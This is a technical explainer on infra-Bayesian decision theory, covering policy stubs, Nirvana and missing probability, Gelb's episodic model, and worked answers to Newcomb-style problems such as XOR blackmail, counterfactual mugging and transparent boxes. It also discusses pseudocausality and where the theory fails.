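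Combining hypotheses into a prior also has to start with the full policies. Suppose the candidate gives equal weight to the interviewer who hires only honest people and to a crooked one who hires only thieves. Whichever full policy he follows, his chance of being hired is one half, so the stub "apply" should also get one half. But each hypothesis alone gives that stub every probability from 0 to 1, and mixing those two sets gives the whole range again. Murphy could push the chance down to 0 by treating the candidate as a thief when he faces the first interviewer and as honest when he faces the second. Appel and Kosoy note that the order of mixing changes the result, and their rule mixes the hypotheses at the full policies first.

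### What the stubs are for

Full policies are enough to specify a hypothesis and are often more convenient, so it isn't obvious why the 2020 theory needs stubs. The most explicit reason is technical. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, part of the 2020 theory, must show that a hypothesis derived from a set of environments still has that form after an update. An environment with a weight and a constant corresponds to a choice of one a-measure for each partial policy, with all the choices agreeing under projection. An update can add limit points to the sets, and for each limit point the proof has to find a choice of this kind that produces it.

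This means taking an infinite sequence of such choices and finding a subsequence that converges for every policy at once. Stubs are finite trees built from finitely many actions and observations, so they can be put in a numbered list. The usual argument is to pick a subsequence that converges on the first stub, then a subsequence of that one that also converges on the second, and so on down the list. This doesn't work directly for full policies, since there are too many to list, but convergence on the stubs is enough because they determine everything else.

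Appel and Kosoy also give a more intuitive reason, related to continuity. They say that one should be able to use bounded commitments to find out how an environment depends on the agent's policy, without having to commit for all time. A stub is a bounded commitment, so the candidate can learn what the interviewer rewards by fixing his behaviour for his first weeks in the building, if she looks no further ahead than that.

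The construction that adds Nirvana suggests a further reason, though this is an inference from how the definitions work. To turn a hypothesis into a set of environments, Appel and Kosoy need to know what happens when the agent departs from the policy written into an environment. Suppose the written policy is P and the agent's policy is P′, which differs only in waiting when the lamp is off. Their common part is the stub "press, then wait if on". Up to the end of that stub, the agent's experience follows the projection of P's distribution. One branch, "press, off", is unfinished and has a probability of 0.3. The construction completes it with the agent's next action, followed by Nirvana:

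- press, on, wait, on: 0.5
- press, on, wait, off: 0.2
- press, off, wait, Nirvana: 0.3

The general rule does this for every stub that the agent's policy extends, starting with the empty one, and adds the results to the policy's own set. Murphy never picks an a-measure that contains Nirvana, so these additions don't change any policy's value. When every wrong prediction has some chance of being detected, the enlarged sets correspond to ordinary environments, and removing all the a-measures that contain Nirvana recovers the original hypothesis. A theory that used only full policies would need another way to record where two policies diverge, because a full policy has no unfinished branches.

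### Updating and undecided agents

Updating also requires partial policies, but these are usually not stubs. After a history such as "press, on", the agent needs to know what it would have done on every other branch, because the update rule adds the utility of those branches to the constants. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a partial policy that includes the actions leading to the observed history and is defined everywhere except after it. In an endless game, this policy continues forever on the branches that did not happen, so it is not a stub. To evaluate a continuation, the agent joins it to this partial policy, looks up Θ for the combined policy, and then updates.

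Renormalisation also uses the belief function's value at the partial policy itself. Suppose that after the agent presses, the lamp is on or off with equal probability. If it is off, a predictor gives the agent a utility of 0.8 if the agent would have waited with the lamp on, and 0.2 if it would have pressed again. When the lamp is on, the constant is therefore 0.4 for waiting and 0.1 for pressing. Renormalisation must subtract the same amount from both, since subtracting 0.4 from one and 0.1 from the other would erase the predictor's influence on the choice. By the second consistency equation, the unfinished policy is worth the minimum over all ways of finishing it, which is 0.1 if everything after "press, on" counts as 0. The agent subtracts 0.1 from each constant and divides by 0.8, the gap between the best case of 0.9 and the worst case of 0.1. This leaves a constant of 0.375 for waiting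 and 0 for pressing.

An agent that updates this way must know its entire policy for the branches it is no longer on. Appel and Kosoy admit that no real agent does, and they offer the rule as a theoretical standard.

Stubs allow an agent to hold beliefs before it has decided what to do later, but those beliefs can be very weak. The same minimum applies to any unfinished policy, so Murphy in effect chooses the rest of the policy as well as the environment. The candidate who has decided only to apply is guaranteed nothing, even if he is almost sure to turn out honest, because his belief describes only what holds however he later behaves and doesn't predict that behaviour. This matters little in a world without predictors, where later choices do not affect earlier observations. The more his environment responds to his policy, the further ahead he has to commit before his beliefs become informative.

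### The theory without stubs

A stub is finite, but there are a great many of them. With two actions and two observations, the number that are undefined after t rounds is

N(t) = 1 + 2 × N(t − 1)², with N(0) = 1,

because a stub is either empty or consists of a first action and a shorter stub after each observation. This gives 3, 19, 723 and 1,045,459 for one to four rounds. Only 32,768 of the stubs for four rounds are complete, so including unfinished policies increases the number of cases about thirtyfold. The set for even a single stub may also be difficult to compute, since the definition places no limit on how complex Murphy's options are. Stubs make hypotheses easier to approximate and to reason about, but they do not give an embedded agent a way to fit its calculations into its hardware.

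Appel soon stopped using policy stubs as the starting point. In 2021 he described the 2020 treatment as overloaded with technical machinery and defined a belief function on full policies alone, citing the Isomorphism Theorem as justification. The new definition's five conditions include a limit on how strongly values can react to changes in utility, a weaker form of continuity, and a requirement that a policy's set contain only histories the policy can produce.

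The sequence that Kosoy and Appel now recommend to newcomers also works with full policies. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* proves continuity using a sequence of full policies that approaches a limit. For any time T, all policies late enough in the sequence give the same actions as the limit up to T. The proof then sorts infinite histories into finitely many groups whose members agree up to T. Two histories in the same group are at most γᵀ apart, so expected values that depend smoothly on the history differ only slightly, by an amount that vanishes as T grows. Stubs provide the same finite approximation, but this proof doesn't need partial policies as separate objects. The approximation is easier here because the sets come from ordinary environments, which cannot respond to a late change in the policy before it occurs.

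For predictors, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* avoids stubs by dividing the interaction into episodes of fixed length, so the policy written into the hidden state has to cover only one episode. The lamp game has eight such policies, the same eight trees as in the last row of the first table. Missing probability replaces Nirvana, so unfinished histories don't need to be completed.

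The simplification limits how far ahead a predictor can look, because the observations in each episode depend only on the agent's policy for that episode. It excludes an Omega that always looks a hundred rounds ahead, which would eventually look past the end of any episode, however long. The 2020 definition covers this case, because Omega's behaviour up to any given round depends only on a policy stub that extends a hundred rounds further.

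## What does the theory recommend in the standard prediction problems?

Gelb's 2025 formulation is compact enough for a reader to work out the theory's answers by hand. It divides time into episodes and uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities. Murphy therefore maximizes expected loss, and the agent picks the policy that minimizes this maximum.

### Missing probability and stored predictions

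A contribution gives each outcome a non-negative number, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. Gelb interprets the shortfall as the probability of a logical contradiction. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the one giving every outcome 0. It must also be downward closed, meaning that if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one too. The expected loss over a supracontribution Θ is

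E_Θ(L) = max { Σ θ(x)L(x) : θ in Θ },

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Losses are never negative, so a smaller contribution can't have a larger expected loss, and the options that downward closure adds are no use to Murphy.

Missing probability adds nothing to the sum. It has the same effect as an outcome with a loss of 0, the best there is, and this is how it does the work of Nirvana. Suppose that a distribution μ keeps only a fraction λ of its probability, so that its expected loss is λE_μ[L]. If utility is 1 − L, the a-measure (λμ, 1 − λ) has the value

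λE_μ[1 − L] + (1 − λ) = 1 − λE_μ[L].

Maximising this value is the same as minimising the expected loss. Missing probability is therefore another notation for the finite version of Nirvana, which has a utility of 1.

Gelb also describes a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest fraction p for which the supracontribution contains p times that distribution. Every member of an ordinary credal set has degree 1. Halpern and Leung had earlier studied equivalent objects, which they called weighted probability measures. They recommended minimising regret (the gap between the agent's result and the best one available) instead of loss.

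The model of the world has a hidden state with two parts, a policy and the observations so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation. At the start, Murphy may store any policy in the state, and what happens next depends on the agent's action:

1. If the action agrees with the stored policy and the episode is not over, the stored policy stays the same. The policy-dependent environment ν then gives the probabilities of the next observation, with the stored policy as its input.
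2. If the action contradicts the stored policy, the only contribution left is the one that gives every outcome 0, so all the probability on that branch vanishes.
3. If the episode has ended, Murphy may again store any policy, and a new episode begins.

To evaluate a policy for one episode, the agent computes the policy's expected loss against each policy that Murphy could store and takes the largest. Murphy may also randomise, but this can't increase the worst-case loss, because an average of several losses never exceeds the largest of them.

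### XOR blackmail

A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict the agent perfectly. He drafts a letter stating that exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and the agent will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. He sends the letter if and only if it is true. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".)

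The chance of termites is 1% whether the agent pays or refuses. An agent that pays gets the letter whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time, while an agent that refuses gets it only when there are termites. Gelb sets the loss at 0 if the agent loses nothing, 0.001 if it loses $1,000 and 1 if it loses $1,000,000.

| Agent's policy | Murphy stores "pay" | Murphy stores "refuse" | Worst case |
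|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (0.01 vanishes) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (0.99 vanishes) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the agent pays and Murphy has stored "refuse", the letter arrives only when there are termites. Paying then contradicts the stored policy, so the one bad branch disappears and Murphy gains nothing by storing "refuse". If the agent refuses and Murphy has stored "pay", the 99% of cases with a letter disappear, but the 1% with termites and no letter remain. Refusing therefore has an expected loss of 0.01 whichever prediction Murphy stores. The agent refuses, which saves it $990 on average.

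An evidential agent pays after receiving the letter. Because the letter is true, paying would show that the house has no termites and refusing would show that it does, so the agent expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. A causal agent refuses because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

The infra-Bayesian agent receives the same letter but refuses to pay, because it still counts the losses from the branch without a letter. If the stored policy is "pay", that branch adds 0.01 to the expected loss, from the 1% chance of termites. If the stored policy is "refuse", it adds nothing. Paying now therefore gives a total expected loss of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 if the stored policy is "pay" and 0 if it is "refuse". Refusing now gives 0.01 under either policy. These values match the table, as dynamic consistency requires.

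*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version of the problem, with a stock-trading AI in place of the homeowner. The AI faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer is an honest researcher with access to its source code. An AI that pays gets the message 99.6% of the time and suffers the scandal exactly as often as one that refuses. Philosophers have tried to repair evidential decision theory by letting the agent reconsider after it learns what it was about to do, but the paper judges these attempts largely unsuccessful.

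Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two well-known repairs, the "tickle defence" and "ratification", don't stop an evidential agent from paying the blackmailer. The tickle defence assumes that an agent can notice its own inclination to act, after which the act itself provides no further evidence. Ratification allows only choices that still look best once the agent supposes it has made them. The tickle defence fails because a true letter makes payment proof of a sound house, whatever the agent knows about its own motives. This doesn't apply to an agent that gives paying a probability of zero, because it can't condition on paying.

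### Counterfactual mugging

A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Gelb scales the losses so that winning $10,000 has a loss of 0 and paying $100 has a loss of 1. Ending up with nothing then has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Murphy stores "pay" | Murphy stores "refuse" | Worst case |
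|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 (0.5 vanishes) | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 (0.5 vanishes) | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays. In dollars, paying earns $4,950 on average and refusing earns nothing.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. By the time they decide, they have seen heads, so paying costs $100 and neither causes nor indicates any gain. The infra-Bayesian agent has also seen heads, but it adds the loss it would have had on tails, which is 0 if its stored policy is "pay" and 0.495 if it is "refuse". Its worst-case loss is still 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so it pays.

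This answer is the hardest to accept. Refusing the blackmail letter's demand saves money that the agent still has, but here the agent hands over $100 after learning that it won't get anything back. Its only reason is that the policy looked best before the toss. Someone who thinks that rationality concerns the current act will count this against the theory. The argument for paying is that a predictor may judge agents by their policies many times, and agents that refuse earn nothing each time the coin lands tails.

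### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the box that may hold $1,000,000 is full before it chooses. Suppose Omega leaves this box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw this one empty. A policy must now specify two choices, one for an empty box and one for a full one.

Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to receiving $1,001,000, about 0.001 to $1,000,000 and 1 to $1,000. The table's columns show what Murphy stores. The last column combines the two stored policies that take both boxes when shown an empty box, because the full box never appears under either policy.

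| Agent's policy | One on empty, one on full | One on empty, both on full | Both on empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on empty, one on full | 0.001 | vanishes | vanishes | 0.001 |
| One on empty, both on full | vanishes | 0 | vanishes | 0 |
| Both on empty, one on full | 0.001 | vanishes | 1 | 1 |
| Both on empty, both on full | vanishes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy is to take one box when shown an empty box and both when shown a full one, which earns $1,001,000. Murphy would like to show this agent an empty box, but he can do so only by storing a policy that takes both boxes in that case, which the agent would contradict by taking one. The agent therefore never sees an empty box, so its willingness to leave a visible $1,000 behind costs it nothing.

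The best policy does cost money if Omega can err. If Omega wrongly fills the box or leaves it empty 1% of the time, an agent with the best policy sees an empty box in one episode out of a hundred, takes only that box and gets nothing. It still averages $990,990, while an agent that always takes both boxes averages $11,000.

A causal agent always takes both boxes, so Omega leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An evidential agent does the same if Omega can err, because it can see what each choice would bring. With a perfect Omega, no agent ever sees an empty box and takes it alone, so the evidential agent has to condition on an event with probability zero. Gelb describes evidential decision theory as ill-posed in such cases. That is correct when Omega is perfect, but it overstates how indeterminate the theory is, since even the slightest chance of error produces the definite and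 costly answer of taking both boxes.

### How the classical theories compare

The table gives the average result, in dollars, of each theory's policy when predictors are perfect. The verdicts for Newcomb's original problem are the standard ones, and Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* also reports them.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
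| Newcomb's original problem | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail | −10,000 | −10,990 | −10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0 | 0 | 4,950 |
| Transparent boxes, empty box depends on prediction | 1,000 | 1,000, if defined | 1,001,000 |

Causal theorists reject Gelb's definition of the optimal policy, so her comparison of the theories can't show them that they are mistaken. It does show that a causal theorist would want to be a different kind of agent if she could choose before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that a causal agent would bind itself to take one box before the predictor looked, if it could. It would also bind itself to the infra-Bayesian policy in every other row.

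Some causal theorists would dispute the first column. Neal's simulation argument for taking one box against a near-perfect predictor seems to apply to counterfactual mugging too. Suppose the mugger simulates the agent whenever the coin lands tails, to find out whether it would have paid. An agent that sees heads can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it thinks each is equally likely and cares about the original's money, a causal agent pays, because paying is as likely to cause a gain of $10,000 as it is to cost $100. The zero in the table assumes that the agent knows it is the original.

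### Is this evidential decision theory without the errors?

A reader of a 2022 introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the Nirvana construction changes nothing of substance. An evidential decision theorist who gives zero credence to Omega predicting wrongly would also take one box, and Nirvana seems to assign that zero in disguise. The author agreed that the two approaches match exactly in Newcomb's problem, but replied that they differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent updates on the coin and refuses to pay, while the infra-Bayesian agent still counts the branch that the coin ruled out.

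The two theories also differ on XOR blackmail, where the evidential agent fails even though the blackmailer never makes a mistake. So removing the worlds where the predictor is wrong isn't enough to make the theories equivalent.

The reply doesn't answer a stronger form of the objection. Before seeing anything, an evidential agent could choose the whole policy that would be the best news. It would then refuse the blackmailer, pay the mugger and take one box even when it sees that the box is empty. Another reader of the same introduction similarly asked why one shouldn't simply combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory. That combination gives the same recommendations as infra-Bayesianism for the problems in the table. Each problem supplies exact probabilities for every policy, and Murphy can do no better than predict correctly, so the infra-Bayesian calculation reduces to the expected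 loss under ν.

Infra-Bayesian and updateless Bayesian decision theory can recommend different actions when the agent doesn't know all the probabilities. Suppose the mugger's coin is biased and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 50% and 99.5%. If the agent pays, Murphy's worst case is a 99.5% chance of heads, which gives an expected loss of 0.995. Refusing has a loss of 0.990, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. If the upper limit were 90%, the worst-case expected loss from paying would be 0.9, and the agent would pay. An updateless Bayesian has to settle on one probability first. If she spreads her belief evenly between 50% and 99.5%, she expects heads about three quarters of the time and pays.

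Neither answer to the biased coin is obviously right. The example shows that the infra-Bayesian agent pays in counterfactual mugging only if it knows enough about the coin. It pays when the coin is fair and in many other cases, but not for every coin it might be unsure about.

### The cosmic ray problem again

Evidential agents also have trouble with the cosmic ray problem, which involves no predictor. Going left yields 0.4, going right yields 0.5, and being hit by a ray yields 0. The agent goes left because it treats going right as evidence that a ray has hit it. It makes this mistake because it conditions on an action that it is nearly sure it won't take.

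A common remedy is random exploration, so that no action has a negligible probability. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that this fails when a predictor can't tell that the agent is exploring, as in the job interview. It also fails here if rays are more common than exploration. Suppose that a ray sends the agent right once in a million trips and exploration does so once in a billion. A trip to the right is then a thousand times more likely to be caused by a ray than by exploration, and the expected utility conditional on going right is about 0.0005. Going right would look better than going left only if exploration were more than four times as common as rays.

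In the discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a commenter called exploration a hack and argued that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. Another pointed out that learners who choose between slot machines also have to explore. The reply was that those learners explore because what they learn helps them in later rounds. Exploring in a one-off choice only to make the conditional probabilities well defined has no such benefit.

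Appel's 2021 translation doesn't need exploration, but it can lead the agent to choose an action it expects not to take, even when the agent isn't nearly sure of its forecast. Suppose a single distribution gives probability p to going left with no ray and 1 − p to going right because of a ray. In terms of missing probability, the expected loss is 0.6p for choosing left and 1 − p for choosing right, so the agent goes right whenever p is above 0.625. In modal decision theory, by comparison, an agent defies a forecast only if it can prove the forecast.

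Appel's remedy is to include, for each action, a distribution in which the agent probably takes that action. Gelb's model already does this, though she doesn't discuss the cosmic ray problem. Murphy may store any policy at the start of an episode, so there is always a possibility in which the agent does exactly what the state predicts and no probability becomes zero. The calculation doesn't use the agent's forecast of its own behaviour. If rays flip either choice 0.1% of the time, going left has an expected loss of 0.6004 and going right has an expected loss of 0.5005, so the agent goes right. If choosing right causes the ray, going right has a loss of 1, so the agent goes left.

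A modeller still has to define the agent's action carefully. Suppose that going right exposes the agent to a ray half the time, and that the ray turns it left and leaves a loss of 1. Going right then has an expected loss of 0.75, so the agent should go left, where the loss is 0.6. But if the modeller treats the direction the agent physically moves as its action, a ray makes the agent contradict its own policy. Half the probability vanishes whichever policy Murphy has stored, the worst case for going right drops to 0.5, and the agent goes right. The model gives the correct answer only if it defines the action as the agent's decision and includes the ray in ν as a later event.

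### How close is it to functional decision theory?

Gelb suggests that infra-Bayesian decision theory approximates functional decision theory, which she says gives the optimal answer in all her examples. In her view, the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code.

The two theories model the predictor in similar ways, as well as giving the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a functional decision theorist in Newcomb's problem as having a twin inside the predictor's mind who always decides as she does. Gelb's stored policy corresponds to that twin, and the vanishing probability removes the cases in which the agent acts differently from the stored policy.

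The same model applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who reason identically choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because that earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The infra-Bayesian agent cooperates because treating the twin's choice as the stored policy rules out the outcomes in which only one defects.

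The two theories also agree about which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and they call a problem unfair if it rewards agents for how they decide instead of what they decide. Gelb's ν takes only a policy as input, so it can't express a reward for reaching that policy by a particular method.

The theories differ in how they decide what depends on the agent's choice, as the smoking lesion problem shows. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent should smoke, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, doesn't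 contain a model of her decision.

Suppose for simplicity that half the population has the lesion and that exactly those people smoke. A modeller could fill in ν in either of two ways:

| How the modeller sets the chance of cancer | Smoke | Refrain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the frequencies among smokers and non-smokers (99% and 1%) | $11,000 | $990,000 | Refrain |
| The same for both policies (50%) | $501,000 | $500,000 | Smoke |

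The amounts in the first row are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Given these numbers, the infra-Bayesian agent can't distinguish a lesion from a predictor, and it refrains from smoking for the same reason that it takes one box. To get functional decision theory's answer, someone has to specify in ν beforehand that the agent's policy doesn't influence the lesion.

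The precommitment test gives the modeller some guidance. If an agent commits to taking one box before the prediction is made, that changes what the predictor finds, but committing not to smoke doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion. If ν(o | π, h, a) means the probability of o when the environment receives π as its input, the second row is the correct one. An agent that has only watched other people smoke doesn't have this information, and functional decision theory doesn't provide a way to get it either. The agent might learn it from repeated trials with different policies.

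A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned a different output. If she can work out what it does return, she is asking about a mathematical impossibility, and *An environment for studying counterfactuals* treats how to assign probabilities in such cases as an open problem. Gelb's model avoids this problem because ν is an ordinary function with a value for every policy, including those the agent won't adopt. Once someone has specified ν, a short program can fill in the tables for the blackmailer, the mugger and the boxes. So the claim about code is right about the decision rule, which is more definite than the one in functional decision theory. It is more definite partly because the hypothesis has to include what functional decision theorists try to derive.

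A calculation that is possible in principle may also require too much computation in practice. With two actions and two observations, there are 32,768 policies for four rounds and about 2.1 billion for five. A program that compares every policy with every stored policy would check more than four billion billion pairs for a single five-round episode. It could skip many of them, but Gelb's definitions don't include a faster method.

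Gelb supports the approximation with worked examples and a theorem about when the agent's loss approaches the optimum under ν. The theorem does not mention functional decision theory, so connecting the two requires accepting that the optimal policy under ν is the one a functional decision theorist would choose. The agent misses that policy in only one of her examples, the version of the transparent boxes problem in which Omega predicts what the agent does on seeing a full box.

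## Which kinds of policy dependence can it not handle?

Gelb's agent gets only one example wrong, which is another game with two transparent boxes. Omega, a perfect predictor, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the box full. In the version that the agent solved, Omega's decision depended on what the agent would do if it saw the box empty.

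A policy again specifies one action for an empty box and one for a full box. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 for receiving $1,000,000, 0.999 for receiving $1,000 and 1 for receiving nothing. In the table, the true loss is what the agent loses when Omega predicts it correctly. The modelled loss is the most that Murphy can make it lose by choosing which prediction to store.

| Agent's policy | What a perfect Omega does | True loss | Modelled loss |
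|---|---|---|---|
| One on empty, one on full | Fills the box | 0 | 1 |
| One on empty, both on full | Leaves it empty | 1 | 1 |
| Both on empty, one on full | Fills the box | 0 | 0.999 |
| Both on empty, both on full | Leaves it empty | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the true losses, the agent should take one box when it sees that the second box is full, and what it would do if that box were empty doesn't matter. The infra-Bayesian agent instead strictly prefers to take both boxes when the second is empty and is indifferent when it is full.

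Suppose the agent would take both boxes if it saw an empty box, but only one if it saw a full box. Murphy stores the policy of taking both in either case, so Omega leaves the box empty. The agent takes both, as the stored policy prescribes, and gets $1,000. The stored policy is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but no full box ever appears, so the agent never contradicts the policy and no probability becomes zero. In the version the agent solved, a harmful false prediction led to the situation it was about, where the agent could act differently.

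An indifferent agent may still do well if it happens to settle on taking one box when it sees a full one, because a real Omega that predicts correctly will then give it $1,000,000 every time. But the agent has no reason to settle on that policy under the model, because its guaranteed payoff is $1,000 either way.

According to Appel and Kosoy's rule of thumb, a perfect predictor causes this trouble if the agent has to make a good situation worse for that situation to arise at all, for instance by leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is full. The job interview is such a case if the interviewer is infallible, because the candidate has to forgo stealing to get hired. A perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent that situation from arising, for instance by leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is empty.

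### Pseudocausality

Gelb's condition for excluding such problems is called pseudocausality. Let ν be the policy-dependent environment, and write supp(ν^π) for the set of complete histories that have a positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor expects π. Write C(π) for the set of histories in which every action agrees with π, whatever the observations are. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

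if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

Suppose the agent follows π* but Murphy stores π as its prediction. If every history that could occur under that prediction is also consistent with π*, the agent never contradicts the prediction and suffers the same loss as an agent that follows π. Pseudocausality requires that such a false prediction do no harm.

The full-box problem has two optimal policies, and both fail the test. The first always takes one box. Compare it with a policy that takes one box when the box is empty and both when it is full. An agent following that policy always sees an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. The first optimal policy would also take an empty box alone, so it fits this history even though the agent's policy is not optimal. The second optimal policy takes both boxes when the box is empty and one when it is full. It fails because an agent that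 always takes both boxes sees an empty box and gets $1,000, and the second policy would do the same on seeing an empty box.

Gelb proves that if a repeated problem is pseudocausal, the lowest loss the agent can achieve in the model converges to the true optimum as the agent becomes more patient. Any family of policies that is optimal for the model in this limit is also optimal for the real problem.

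Half of the argument is simple. Murphy can always store the agent's actual policy, so no policy has a modelled loss below its true loss. For the other half, let the agent follow π* in every episode, and let L* be its true loss. Murphy can push the loss in an episode above L* only by storing a policy that the agent has some chance of contradicting, because pseudocausality makes all other false predictions harmless. There are finitely many policies he can store, so there is a number α below 1 such that each harmful prediction leaves at most a fraction α of the probability. After m harmful predictions, at most α^m is left. Each of those episodes adds at most 1 to the total loss, so the mean loss over n episodes is at most

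L* + mα^m / n.

However many harmful predictions Murphy makes, mα^m never exceeds a fixed maximum, so the total harm he can do is limited. Its effect on the mean disappears as n grows.

### How noise and repetition help

Gelb also considers an Omega that mistakenly fills the box with probability ε when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. An agent can now end up with $1,001,000, so Gelb rescales the loss. It is now 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for nothing.

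Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the agent takes both boxes when it sees an empty box and only the one box when it sees a full one. In a single episode, Murphy again stores the policy of always taking both. The box is empty 99% of the time, and the agent then loses 0.999. The other 1% of the time, the agent takes only the full box, which contradicts the stored policy, so this probability vanishes. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or 0.989. An agent that always takes both boxes has the same expected loss, because it gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the box is full. As before, the agent is therefore indifferent between the two policies in a single episode.

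Repeating the problem breaks the tie. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts Murphy's prediction, so its mean loss stays at 0.989. An agent that would take one box if it saw that the box was full has a 1% chance of contradicting the prediction in each episode. A contradiction removes the entire history, including the losses from earlier episodes. With two episodes, this second agent's mean loss is 0.979, already lower than 0.989.

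If Murphy makes the false prediction in m out of n episodes, the mean loss is

0.99^m × [0.999m + 0.001(n − m)] / n.

The second term in the brackets is small unless n is very large. Without it, the total loss is greatest when m is about 100. About 37% of the probability then remains, and the total loss is about 37. The mean loss is therefore close to 37/n for moderate n, well above the 0.001 that the agent would lose if Omega always predicted it correctly.

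| Episodes | False predictions that suit Murphy best | Mean loss if the agent takes one box on full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0010 |

Beyond about 99,000 episodes, Murphy does best by always predicting correctly. At that point, the agent's small losses from leaving $1,000 behind add up to about 99, and a single false prediction would add a loss of about 1 but put 1% of the accumulated losses at risk.

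This takes longer when Omega makes fewer mistakes. If Omega's error rate is ε, Murphy can make about 1/ε false predictions before making more stops benefiting him, causing a total loss of about 0.37/ε. At an error rate of one in a million, he can keep up the false prediction for about a million episodes. Enough repetition brings the modelled loss down to the true optimum for any fixed error rate, but making Omega more accurate without adding episodes brings the loss back up towards 0.999.

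Appel and Kosoy describe another way to expose false predictions, using exploration. Occasionally, a coin flip that Omega can foresee makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends. Suppose the stored prediction is that the agent always intends to take both boxes. When the coin is about to reverse the agent's action, Omega expects the agent to take one box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take it alone, which contradicts the prediction, even though the coin then makes it take both. This gives every false prediction some chance of exposure, but it requires the modeller to change the problem.

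### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Gelb's condition depends on which policies are optimal, and therefore on the losses. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy had already classified hypotheses without reference to the losses. A belief function Θ is causal if some set of ordinary environments produces it. It is pseudocausal if the following holds for every pair of policies π and π′: if Θ(π) allows a distribution in which every possible history fits π′, then Θ(π′) allows that distribution too. Acausal hypotheses don't have to meet either condition.

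Appel's 2021 account describes the same classes by what Murphy settles before the agent acts.

| Class | What Murphy settles in advance | How the agent's choice matters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A response to every possible action | The world responds to its actions | A slot machine |
| Pseudocausal | A complete history | Its actions can contradict some histories | XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging |
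| Acausal | A history and the policy that goes with it | Its policy determines which histories are possible | Full-box problem with a perfect Omega |

In the full-box problem, the set for the policy of always taking both boxes contains the history in which the box is empty and the agent takes both. The policy of taking both when the box is empty and one when it is full is also consistent with this history, but its set doesn't contain it, so the hypothesis is not pseudocausal. Adding the history to that set would satisfy the condition, but it would also let Murphy choose that history, which causes the wrong answer.

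The 2020 condition is stricter than Gelb's. In the version where Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty, an agent that always takes one box finds a full box and takes it. An agent that would take both on empty and one on full could produce the same history, but Omega leaves its box empty, so the hypothesis fails the 2020 condition. The infra-Bayesian agent still finds the best policy, because the missing history is better for the agent than what actually happens, and Murphy would not choose it anyway.

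Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one without changing the value of any policy. Turning an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one means deleting the policy attached to each history, so that the world may mispredict the agent. This can lower the value of some policies, as in the full-box problem.

### How much the value of Nirvana matters

If Nirvana is infinitely good, the agent gets the noisy full-box problem right in a single episode, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a contradiction deters Murphy. Missing probability has only finite value, so Gelb's agent needs repeated episodes.

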